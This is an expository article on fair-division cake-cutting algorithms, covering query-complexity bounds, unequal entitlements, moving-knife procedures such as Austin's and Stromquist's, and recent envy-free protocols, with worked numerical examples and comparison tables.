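Even and Paz conjectured that no deterministic method (one without random choices) could work with a number of cut questions proportional to n. Robertson and Webb wrote in 1998 that they would bet against any substantial improvement on n log n. Arndt and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2026 with their *Late-Early algorithm*. They had set out to prove the conjecture, but their proof covered only methods that, like halving, settle one position on the cake before moving to another. The proof failed for methods that question one agent at length, so they looked for an algorithm of that kind.

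Each agent has n − 1 imaginary marks that divide the cake into n slices she values equally. Her jth mark is *early* if it is among the j leftmost of all the agents' jth marks, and *late* otherwise. The referee picks one agent. If her first mark is early, she can safely take the first slice, and if her last mark is late, she can safely take the last slice. Otherwise her first mark is late and her last is early, so some late mark j is followed by an early mark j + 1. At least j other agents then value the cake to the left of mark j at j/n or more, and at least n − j − 1 others value the cake to the right of mark j + 1 at (n − j − 1)/n or more. In the simplest case, she takes the slice between the two marks, the others split into groups of j and n − j − 1, and the referee repeats the search in each group. The number of cut questions in each search is about the logarithm of the smaller group's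 size, and the total over the whole division is of order n. However, to find out whether a mark is early, the referee has to ask all the other agents to evaluate the cake to its left, so the total number of evaluations is of order n².

For example, Ann marks 0.333 and 0.667. Her first mark is late, to the right of Cara's, and her second is early, to the left of Bob's. Ann takes the middle slice, Cara the left and Bob the right, after two cut questions and four evaluations. Cara and Bob each value their own slice at 0.556.

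The harder case is when another agent's slice between marks j and j + 1 lies inside the chosen agent's slice. That agent would get too little on either side. But then there must also be an agent whose slice contains the chosen agent's slice and who would be content on either side. This lets the referee make a single cut and form two groups. Some members may value their group's part at up to 1/n less than the usual requirement. Arndt and colleagues prove that each group can still give every member 1/n, because once a suitable member takes the first slice, enough remains for the rest.

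| Method | Cut questions | Evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|
| One piece at a time | order n² | none |
| Even and Paz's halving | order n log n | none |
| Even and Paz's randomised halving | order n on average | order n log n on average |
| Late-Early | order n | order n² |

The randomised version uses fewer cut questions because a referee who picks agents at random can find a suitable place to divide the group from about log n marks.

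### Why n log n questions are still necessary

Gerhard Woeginger and Jiří Sgall proved in 2007 that a deterministic method needs at least order n log n questions, counting cuts and evaluations together, if each agent must receive a single slice. Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs later proved the same bound without the single-slice condition. The Late-Early algorithm is consistent with both results, because its n² evaluations take the total well above n log n. Halving needs fewer questions in total, so Late-Early is an improvement only if marking the cake takes much more effort than judging a mark someone else has made.

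The lower bound comes from cakes that allow only one order of the agents from left to right. The referee has to find that order among n! possibilities. For these cakes, each answer shows only whether an agent's place is before, at or after some position. With three possible answers per question, the referee needs at least log₃(n!) questions, which is 14 for ten agents and about 5,400 for a thousand.

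Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026), in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake*, prove that procedures that make random choices also need on the order of n log n questions on average when each agent receives a single slice. It is unknown whether this holds when agents may receive several pieces.

It is also unclear how many evaluations a method with order n cuts needs. In August 2026 Nisarg Shah announced a deterministic algorithm, found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol, that reduces the number of evaluations to order n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Shah planned to make the proof more readable before releasing it.

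### Why unequal claims defeat the simple rule

Agents may have unequal claims, for example because they paid different amounts for a holiday house. If their claims add up to 1, each agent should get a share worth at least her claim times her value for the whole. Having each agent call when the piece behind the knife is worth her claim doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose Ada has a claim to 0.8 of the cake and Ben to 0.2. Ada values the left half at 0.7 and the right half at 0.3, spread evenly over each half, and Ben values the whole cake evenly. Ada would call when the knife had crossed 0.667 of the cake, but Ben calls at 0.2 and leaves with a slice worth 0.28 to her. She gets the rest, which she values at 0.72, less than her claim of 0.8.

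When claims are equal, the amount an agent wants is also the most she can let one other agent take. Ada, however, wants 0.8 and can let another agent take at most 0.2. To prevent a greater loss, she would have to call at 0.143, but she would then receive a piece worth only 0.2.

Starting the knife at the other end would help here, since Ben would take a slice worth only 0.12 to Ada. But one cut is not always enough. If Ada has a claim to 0.55 and values only the two ends of the cake, at 0.5 each, she needs something from both ends. If Ben wants only the middle, they need two cuts.

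### Splitting claims into equal units

Steinhaus noted in 1948 that the equal-claims method extends to fractional claims. If D is their common denominator, the referee splits the claims into D equal units and treats each unit as a separate agent with its owner's tastes. For example, if Ada's claim is 4/5 and Ben's is 1/5, Ada has four units and Ben has one.

With five units, Ada calls for her first at 0.143. She calls for her next two at 0.286 and 0.429, each time before Ben. Ada and Ben then have one unit left each. Ada calls at 0.667, and Ben would have called at 0.714. Ada's four pieces form one slice worth exactly 0.8 to her, and Ben gets the last third of the cake.

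Here the pieces happen to join up, but Segal-Halevi (2018) notes in *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements* that the method may need D − 1 cuts in general. Claims of 0.59 and 0.41 have a common denominator of D = 100, so the two agents might have to make 99 cuts and end up with many tiny pieces.

Cseh and Fleiner avoid most of this work by halving the total claim, D. Every agent marks the point that divides the D units as evenly as possible. The referee adds up the agents' claims in the order of their marks, from left to right, until the total reaches the smaller half of D, then cuts at the mark of the last agent added. If her claim takes the total past that half, she joins the groups on both sides of the cut, with part of her claim in each. This takes at most 2(n − 1)⌈log₂ D⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. All members of a group answer the same question, and nobody has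 to state a value.

*Disproportionate division* (Crew, Narayanan and Spirkl, 2019) also uses a method for two agents that needs at most two cuts. Suppose Ben's claim is 2/5. Ada marks off five slices of equal value to her, and they treat the two ends of the cake as joined, so that the slices form a ring. The ring contains five pairs of neighbouring slices, and each slice belongs to two of them. The pairs are therefore worth 2/5 on average to Ben, so at least one is worth 2/5 or more. He takes that pair, and Ada keeps the other three slices, which are worth exactly 3/5 to her.

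The table compares the three methods for claims of 0.59 and 0.41.

| Method | Questions, at most | Cuts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, with Even and Paz's halving | 700 | 99 |
| Cseh and Fleiner | 14 | 7 |
| Ring of 100 equal slices | 198 | 2 |

With more agents, nobody knows the smallest number of cuts that is always enough. Segal-Halevi proves that n agents may need 2n − 2. With three agents, suppose one has a claim to 0.7 and values three separate stretches equally, while the other two each want only the gap between two neighboring stretches, a different gap for each. Two stretches are worth only 0.667 to the first agent, so she needs part of all three. A piece that ran from one stretch to the next would include everything another agent wants, so she needs three separate pieces. The others need one each, which makes four cuts.

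Crew and colleagues prove that 3n − 4 cuts are always enough, and conjecture that 2n − 2 are. The survey *Using the KKM theorem* (2024) still lists the exact number as an open problem. For three agents, that number is either four or five, and Segal-Halevi gives claims of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 as the simplest unsolved case. Four cuts are enough if one of the three agents claims exactly half.

### Claims that are not fractions

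Splitting into units is impossible if a claim is an irrational number. Brandl and Mackenzie give the example of a will that leaves land to a child and a grandchild, and requires the child's share to equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's. The claims are then about 0.618 and 0.382, and their exact values have no common denominator.

Cseh and Fleiner solve such cases by using the agents' disagreements.

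1. The grandchild marks a piece worth exactly 0.382 to him, and the child evaluates it.
2. If it is worth 0.382 or less to her, he takes it. The rest is worth at least 0.618 to her.
3. If it is worth more to her, she takes it, and they divide the rest according to what each still lacks.

Suppose the piece is worth 0.5 to the child. She still lacks 0.118, which is 0.236 of what the rest is worth to her. The grandchild lacks 0.382, which is 0.618 of what the rest is worth to him. These new claims add up to 0.854, which is less than 1, so the referee can round them up to 1/3 and 2/3 and continue with ordinary fractions.

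If the piece is worth only 0.383 to the child, the new claims add up to about 0.999, and the smallest denominator that leaves room for both is 21. The closer the two valuations are, the larger the denominator can be and the more questions the referee may have to ask. The method always ends, but the number of questions it will take can't be known in advance.

Brandl and Mackenzie prove that every method has this defect. When two agents' claims have a common denominator above c, no method is guaranteed to finish within log₂ log₂(2c) questions, rounded down. For example, if the denominator is above 32,768, no method is guaranteed to finish within four questions. A fixed limit on the number of questions exists even for envy-free division among a million people, but none is possible for irrational claims, because they have no common denominator. This is why the five known methods for irrational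 claims are all finite but have no fixed limit.

In practice the heirs could agree to round their claims to 0.618 and 0.382. Cseh and Fleiner's method for fractions would then take at most 20 questions, and neither heir would lose as much as a thousandth of the land's value.

### Unequal claims when values do not add up

What an unequal claim should guarantee is unresolved for non-additive utility. Two thirds of an agent's value for the whole is a poor target because it depends on the scale of her utility. Maxmin doesn't apply either, since it assumes that all agents have equal claims to the shares in a partition. Bogomolnaia and Moulin define their guarantees only for equal claims.

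When claims are split into units, the share an agent secures can depend on the size of the units. When the baker shares the curved tray equally with one other agent, she plans to stop the knife at 0.618 and secures 0.382. If the referee instead treats each half as two quarters, she plans four equally good slices, which end at 0.434, 0.623, 0.811 and 1. If the other agent gets the first two, the baker gets only 0.377 units of flour, so her share is worth 0.377. This is less than the 0.382 she secured before, although her claim is still one half.

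If the manna is a bundle of measurable goods, the referee can at least give an agent with a claim to two thirds of it two thirds of every good. This extends the equal split to unequal claims and has the same weakness, which is that agents who want different goods could all do better with a different division.

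## Using several knives for exact shares or no envy

An agent guaranteed a 1/n share may still envy someone else, as Cara envied Ann, and may end up with much less than the others. Small groups can do better by moving several knives at once.

### Two knives and exactly half each

In 1982 A. K. Austin showed how two agents can find a piece that both value at exactly 1/2. Let Ann have density 1 and Bob density 2x, as before. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* sets out the steps:

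1. Ann holds one knife at the left end of the cake and a second where the piece between them is worth 1/2 to her.
2. She moves both knives to the right, always keeping a value of 1/2 between them. If nobody calls, the left knife ends where the right knife started, and the right knife ends at the right end of the cake.
3. Bob calls "stop" when the piece between the knives is worth 1/2 to him.
4. They cut at both knives and toss a coin. One gets the inside piece, and the other gets the two outside parts.

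The *intermediate value theorem* ensures that Bob has a moment to call. It says that a quantity that changes without jumps takes every value between its first and its last. Let m be Ann's midpoint, where the right knife starts, and let b be Bob's value for the cake to the left of m. The piece between the knives is worth b to Bob at the start. At the end it is the cake to the right of m, which is worth 1 − b to him. If b is below 1/2, then 1 − b is above it, and the reverse is also true, so the value must pass through 1/2 on the way. (If b is exactly 1/2, he calls at once.)

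Since Ann cares only about length, her knives are at t and t + 1/2. Bob's value for the piece between them is

(t + 1/2)² − t² = t + 1/4,

which is 1/2 when t = 1/4. They cut at 0.25 and 0.75, and both value the middle half of the cake at 1/2. Any density that rises or falls in a straight line gives the same cuts. An agent with density 3x² would have to solve 4t² + 2t − 1 = 0 and would call later, with the knives at about 0.309 and 0.809.

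The coin toss removes Bob's incentive to cheat. If he always got the inside piece, he could wait until the knives reached 0.5 and 1 and take a piece worth 0.75. With the coin toss, his average share is 1/2 whenever he calls, and calling at the wrong moment only adds risk. Ann can't harm him by moving the knives dishonestly, as long as the referee makes her start and finish at the proper places and forbids jumps. The piece between the knives at the end is then everything that was outside them at the start, so there is still a moment when Bob values the two pieces equally and can call.

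An exact division can give an agent less than divide and choose would. In divide and choose, Ann would cut at 0.5, and Bob would take the right half, worth 0.75 to him. Under Austin's procedure, each gets 0.5. Both procedures guarantee half, so an agent who wants only that gains nothing from the second knife. Austin's procedure is useful to people who would resent an unequal result, and as a step in procedures for larger groups.

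Those procedures often need four equal pieces instead of two. Ann and Bob can get them by halving the cake and then halving each half in the same way, treating the two outside parts as joined. This takes six cuts, at 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. One piece is the centre of the cake, from 0.375 to 0.625, and each of the other three is a pair of strips equally far from the centre.

### Repairing Cara's envy

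In the one-knife procedure, Cara left first with the slice up to 0.184, which was worth 1/3 to her, but she envied Ann. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* describes a remedy in which Cara stays to help.

Cara and one of the others, say Ann, use two knives to divide the rest into two pieces that each of them considers equal in value. One piece is the stretch from 0.388 to 0.796, and the other consists of the parts on either side of it. Bob chooses first among all three pieces, Ann chooses second, and Cara takes what is left.

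- Bob has first choice, so he envies no one.
- Ann values the two new pieces equally, and each is worth at least as much to her as Cara's original slice, because she did not call before Cara. Bob can take only one of them.
- Cara values all three pieces at exactly 1/3.

If Bob and Ann take the new pieces, Bob gets 0.483 and Ann gets 0.408. The method needs three cuts, and one agent may receive two separate parts.

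### A sword and three knives

Three agents can avoid envy with only two cuts, so everyone gets a single slice. In Stromquist's procedure (*How to Cut a Cake Fairly*, 1980), the referee moves a sword from left to right while each agent holds a knife over the cake to the sword's right.

1. Each agent keeps her knife at the point that divides the cake to the right of the sword into two parts of equal value to her. She has to keep adjusting it as the sword moves.
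2. Any agent can call "cut". The referee then cuts at the sword and at the middle one of the three knives.
3. The caller takes the left piece.
4. Of the other two agents, the one whose knife is nearer the sword takes the middle piece. The other takes the right piece.

An agent should call as soon as the left piece is worth as much to her as the better of the other two. She can see all the knives, so she always knows what the three pieces would be.

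If an agent follows this advice and calls, she values the left piece at least as much as either of the others, so she envies no one.

Now suppose someone else calls first. She either hasn't called yet or called at the same instant and lost the tie, so she values the left piece no more than the better of the other two. It remains to show that she gets that better piece in each of the three places her knife can be.

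- If it is nearest the sword, the middle piece contains everything between the sword and her knife. It is worth at least as much to her as the right piece, and she receives it.
- If it is farthest from the sword, the right piece contains everything beyond her knife. She receives that piece, which is at least as good as the middle one.
- If it is the middle knife, the referee cuts at her own balancing point. The two pieces are equally good, and she is happy with either.

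For Ann, Bob and Cara, Ann's knife is always the middle one of the three, at (1 + s)/2 when the sword is at s. Cara calls first, when the left and middle pieces are worth the same to her. The left piece is worth 1 − (1 − s)² to her, and the middle piece is worth (1 − s)² − ((1 − s)/2)², which is three quarters of (1 − s)². These are equal when (1 − s)² = 4/7, so she calls at s ≈ 0.244, and the second cut is at about 0.622.

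| | Cara's piece, 0 to 0.244 | Ann's piece, 0.244 to 0.622 | Bob's piece, 0.622 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Ann | 0.244 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Bob | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.613 |

Cara gets more than the 0.333 she got with one knife, while Ann and Bob get slightly less than their 0.408 and 0.650. The shares still depend on the sword's direction. If it had started at the right end, Bob would have called first and received 0.429, and Cara would have received 0.613.

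The referee must not let agents move their knives in jumps. Suppose two other agents hold their knives at 0.99 until the sword reaches 0.49. Ann values the left piece at 0.49 and the middle piece at 0.50, so she stays silent. If both agents then jump to Ann's knife at 0.745 and one of them calls at once, he takes 0.49 and leaves Ann with 0.255. If the knives move smoothly, the better of the two right-hand pieces loses value to Ann gradually, and she can call when it is worth the same to her as the left piece.

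### What a third agent secures with non-additive utility

The proof for the sword procedure only compares slices, using the fact that a longer slice is no worse, without adding any values. Segal-Halevi lists the procedure among those for additive agents, but notes that it relies on monotone preferences, which is why it fails for a mixed manna. The guarantee therefore also holds for the baker with her curved tray, because her balancing point moves continuously.

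It also gives her at least the one-knife guarantee Γ, because every partition of the tray into three slices contains one worth at least Γ to her, and she gets a slice she likes as much as any of the three. She is still sure of 0.25, and now she also knows she won't envy the other two. But she has to watch three other moving blades, and everyone can see her balancing point throughout, which reveals far more about her tastes than a single call.

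### Trimming a piece for a fourth agent

Stromquist notes that the sword procedure does not extend to larger groups. *A moving-knife solution to the four-person envy-free cake-division problem* (Brams, Taylor and Zwicker, 1997) instead combines Austin's two knives with trimming. The basic version has two phases.

Let the fourth agent be Ivy, who likes the centre of the cake best. Her density rises in a straight line from 0 at the left end to 2 in the middle and falls back to 0 at the right end. Ann and Bob first make the four pieces described above, which they value equally. Cara happens to value them equally too.

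| | Centre | Strips next to the centre | Strips further out | Two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cara | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Ivy | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.063 |

**Phase one** divides everything except a trimming.

1. Ivy trims her favourite piece until it ties with her second favourite. She cuts off the part of the centre from 0.375 to 0.451, worth 0.125 to her, and the referee sets it aside.
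2. Cara chooses any of the four pieces.
3. Ivy chooses next. If the trimmed piece is still there, she must take it.
4. Bob and Ann take the other two pieces.

Cara chooses first. Ivy has two favourites, and Cara can take only one of them. Bob and Ann each get an untrimmed piece worth 1/4 to them, and neither values anyone else's piece more. So there is no envy so far.

**Phase two** divides the trimming. Suppose Ivy has taken the trimmed piece. Ann will not envy Ivy no matter how much of the trimming Ivy now receives, because even all of it would only restore Ivy's piece to the 1/4 that Ann already has. The same is true of Bob. Researchers call this an *irrevocable advantage*, and it allows the procedure to end.

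1. Bob and Cara use Austin's method to divide the trimming into four pieces that both value equally.
2. Ivy chooses first, then Ann, then Cara, and Bob takes the last piece.

Ivy again has first choice. Ann chooses before Cara and Bob, and she has her advantage over Ivy. Cara and Bob value all four pieces equally. Adding these pieces to the earlier shares therefore creates no envy. (If Cara had taken the trimmed piece in phase one, she and Ivy would swap roles in phase two.)

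In this example everyone happens to value the four parts of the trimming equally. Ann ends up with 0.269, Bob with 0.266, Cara with 0.272 and Ivy with 0.344.

The basic version takes 13 cuts: six for the first four pieces, one for the trim and six for the trimming. Brams and colleagues' published version needs only 11. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, moving knives can reduce the number for four agents to five. All of these methods except the sword can give an agent several separate parts. The four-agent method requires additive utility because each agent judges her main piece and her part of the trimming separately before combining them. For a baker, one might be all flour and the other worth nothing without it, so their separate values would not add up to their value together.

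### What stood in the way of a fifth agent

The same plan would work for five agents if three of them could cut a cake into five pieces that all three valued equally. A fourth could trim one piece, the fifth could choose first, and the three who made the pieces would get untrimmed ones. But Austin's method equalises pieces for only two agents. Ann moves the knives through the positions she accepts, and Bob picks the one he also accepts, so the knives can't be adjusted further to satisfy a third agent.

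When only Ann and Bob value the pieces equally, two of the other three agents have to trim. The one who chooses second needs two pieces tied as favourites, and the one who chooses third needs three. Together they may trim three pieces but can be sure of taking only two of them, so Ann or Bob could be left with the third. Starting with six pieces avoids this problem but leaves a whole piece over. Ann and Bob could envy the holder of a trimmed piece who also received that leftover piece, so their advantage is no longer enough to rule out envy.

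A moving-knife procedure for five agents appeared only in 2009, and it had to use the agents' advantages over one another in a new way. It is still unclear whether moving knives can produce exact shares for three agents. *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting* conjectures that approximating such a division with the fewest possible cuts takes a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. If so, no moving-knife procedure of the usual kind can produce exact shares with that few cuts. The paper made the same conjecture about envy-free division among four agents who each receive a single slice, but Hollender and Rubinstein have since found a much faster method for that case, so the remaining conjecture deserves some caution.

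The table shows what the extra knives achieve with additive utility.

| Procedure | Agents | Cuts, at most | What an agent secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One knife | any n | n − 1 | 1/n |
| Austin's two knives | 2 | 2 | exactly 1/2 |
| One knife, then two | 3 | 3 | no envy |
| Stromquist's sword and three knives | 3 | 2 | no envy |
| Brams and colleagues' trimming method | 4 | 11 | no envy |

An agent without envy also gets at least 1/n, because she values her piece at least as much as any other and her values for the n pieces add up to 1. For groups of up to four, the procedures in the lower rows therefore have guarantees at least as strong as the first row's, provided the agents can carry them out.

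### Why questions cannot replace the sword

With one knife, agents can write down their stopping points instead of watching the knife. They cannot do this with several knives, because when Cara should call depends on the changing position of Ann's knife.

*Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* (Stromquist, 2008) proves that if three or more agents must each get a single slice, no finite series of questions is guaranteed to find an envy-free division. This holds even if the number of questions has no limit fixed in advance, and even if the procedure can make random choices.

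The proof uses agents whose tastes leave only one possible pair of cuts, x and y. Here is an example that fits the conditions, with x = 1/3 and y = 2/3:

| | 0 to x | x to y | y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Second agent | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Third agent | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With these cuts, everyone can have a piece worth 0.35. If the middle piece is any wider, the first two agents both insist on it. If it is any narrower, nobody will accept it. If both cuts move to the right, only the second agent might still accept the right-hand piece, and the other two then both insist on the left. (This last step needs a further condition, that all densities lie between about 0.71 and 1.41, so that no two agents disagree too much about the thin strips near the cuts.)

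A referee who asks questions has to find x and y exactly. Stromquist shows that whenever an agent is about to answer with a mark at x, the other two could have slightly different tastes that fit their answers so far but make the only envy-free cuts lie elsewhere, even if the marking agent's tastes stay the same. The referee may therefore never get a mark at the right cuts. Stromquist compares the referee to someone who must guess an arbitrary real number and is told only whether each guess is too high or too low.

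This result does not apply to a moving sword, because the sword passes every point of the cake and the agents in effect answer infinitely many questions. Austin's method also relies on infinitely many answers, since no finite procedure can always divide a cake into exact halves for two agents.

In practice a small error is usually acceptable. Brânzei and Nisan prove that if every agent's density lies between two positive constants, one can imitate the procedures of Austin, Stromquist, and Brams, Taylor and Zwicker to within any error ε by asking on the order of log(1/ε) questions. Each further digit of accuracy takes only a fixed number of extra questions. They add that the one-knife procedure of Dubins and Spanier is the only known moving-knife procedure that can be imitated exactly.

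### Envy-free division for any number of agents

A finite series of questions can prevent envy completely if agents accept scattered pieces. For three agents, the Selfridge–Conway procedure needs at most five cuts. Methods for larger groups took much longer to find. One from 1995 always finishes, but nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need. In 2016 Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first method with a fixed limit on the number of questions for each number of agents, n. The limit is a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below.

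The limit has fallen quickly in 2026. In September, Ye and Bai lowered it to roughly 2ⁿ. In October, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave a procedure that picks random points on the cake and needs about n³⁰ questions on average, whatever the agents' tastes. In November, *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) gave a protocol that uses no randomness. It divides the whole cake without envy among any number of agents, using order n⁶ log n questions in the worst case. Doubling the number of agents multiplies that limit by a little over 64. The best known lower bound is of order n², so there may still be room for improvement.

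Aziz's protocol, like the four-agent procedure, builds on irrevocable advantage. One agent *dominates* another if, in her view, her share exceeds the other's by at least the value of all the undivided cake. The other agent could then receive all the remaining cake without making her envious.

1. One agent cuts the undivided cake into n pieces that she values equally. The protocol trims some of them and gives each agent one, without envy. The trimmings stay undivided.
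2. If there is a group whose members are all dominated by everyone outside it, the outsiders leave with what they have. The members divide the rest among themselves by the same method.
3. Otherwise the protocol looks for an advantage that does not yet amount to domination. It may have to pass some of the new pieces from one agent to another, which can cause a little envy.
4. A second round of trimming removes that envy and gives away most of the undivided cake. The advantage is now larger than what remains, so it becomes a new case of domination.

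There are only about n² pairs of agents, so a suitable group must eventually appear. Deciding who should get which trimmed piece takes the most work. Earlier methods searched through the possible orders of agents and pieces, whose number grows exponentially. Aziz considers all n! possible assignments together and chooses questions that are relevant to many of them at once. Each test either finds the right values or rules out at least half of the remaining assignments, so about n log n tests are enough.

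For four people with a real cake, the trimming method still has the advantage of needing only a small, known number of cuts. Aziz's protocol limits the number of questions, but a person's share may consist of many separate intervals. It is the better choice for ten people who can answer questions but can't coordinate ten knives. If each of them needs a single slice, they must accept either a small amount of envy or the proportional share that one knife guarantees.

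### Two-knife questions for pieces of equal length

Appointment slots and building plots often have a standard size, so each of n agents may have to receive 1/n of the value and exactly 1/n of the length. In *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026) prove that 2n − 2 cuts are always enough for this and sometimes necessary.

At least 2n − 2 cuts are needed if all the agents value only the first 1/n of the cake, and value it evenly. Dividing that stretch equally among them takes n − 1 cuts. Each agent also needs some of the worthless remainder to reach the required length, and dividing the remainder takes another n − 1 cuts.

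Finding such a division with ordinary questions can be impossible, even for two agents with the same tastes. The cuts would have to halve both the length and the value, and any finite number of marks can miss the exact position. Kawase and colleagues therefore let the referee ask two new kinds of question, each of which treats a whole movement of two knives as one step.

- In a *fixed-length question*, the knives stay the same distance apart as they move. Agents raise their hands when the piece between the knives is worth enough to them, and the movement stops when enough hands are up.
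- In a *fixed-value question*, one agent moves the knives so that the piece between them keeps the same value to her, as in Austin's procedure. The movement stops when the piece reaches a required length.

Two agents with Bob's tastes need only one fixed-length question. The knives start at 0 and 0.5, and both agents raise their hands when the knives reach 0.25 and 0.75. The calculation is the same as before because Ann's value for a piece was its length.

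For larger groups, the referee can halve both the cake and the group repeatedly. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cara and Gus must each receive a quarter of the cake's length, and Gus wants only the last quarter. Cara prefers the left half, Bob and Gus prefer the right, and Ann doesn't mind, so the referee cuts at 0.5 without moving any knives. Ann and Cara then split the left half at 0.25, with Cara on the left. Bob and Gus both prefer the right end of their half, so two knives a quarter of the cake apart start at 0.5 and 0.75 and move right. When the knives reach 0.625 and 0.875, both agents value the piece between them as much as the rest of their half, so either can take it.

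| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Own value | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.500 |

They made four cuts, two fewer than the maximum for four agents. When n is a power of two, this method always succeeds with at most n − 1 two-knife questions and 2n − 2 cuts. For other group sizes, Kawase and colleagues use on the order of n² fixed-value questions and n⁵ ordinary ones. The number of cuts then rises to order n log n, and it is unknown whether two-knife questions can always reduce it to 2n − 2.

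If a small shortfall in value is acceptable, the agents don't need moving knives. A referee can ask on the order of n²/ε ordinary questions and give each agent a share of exactly the right length, worth at least 1/n − ε to them, using at most 2n − 2 cuts.
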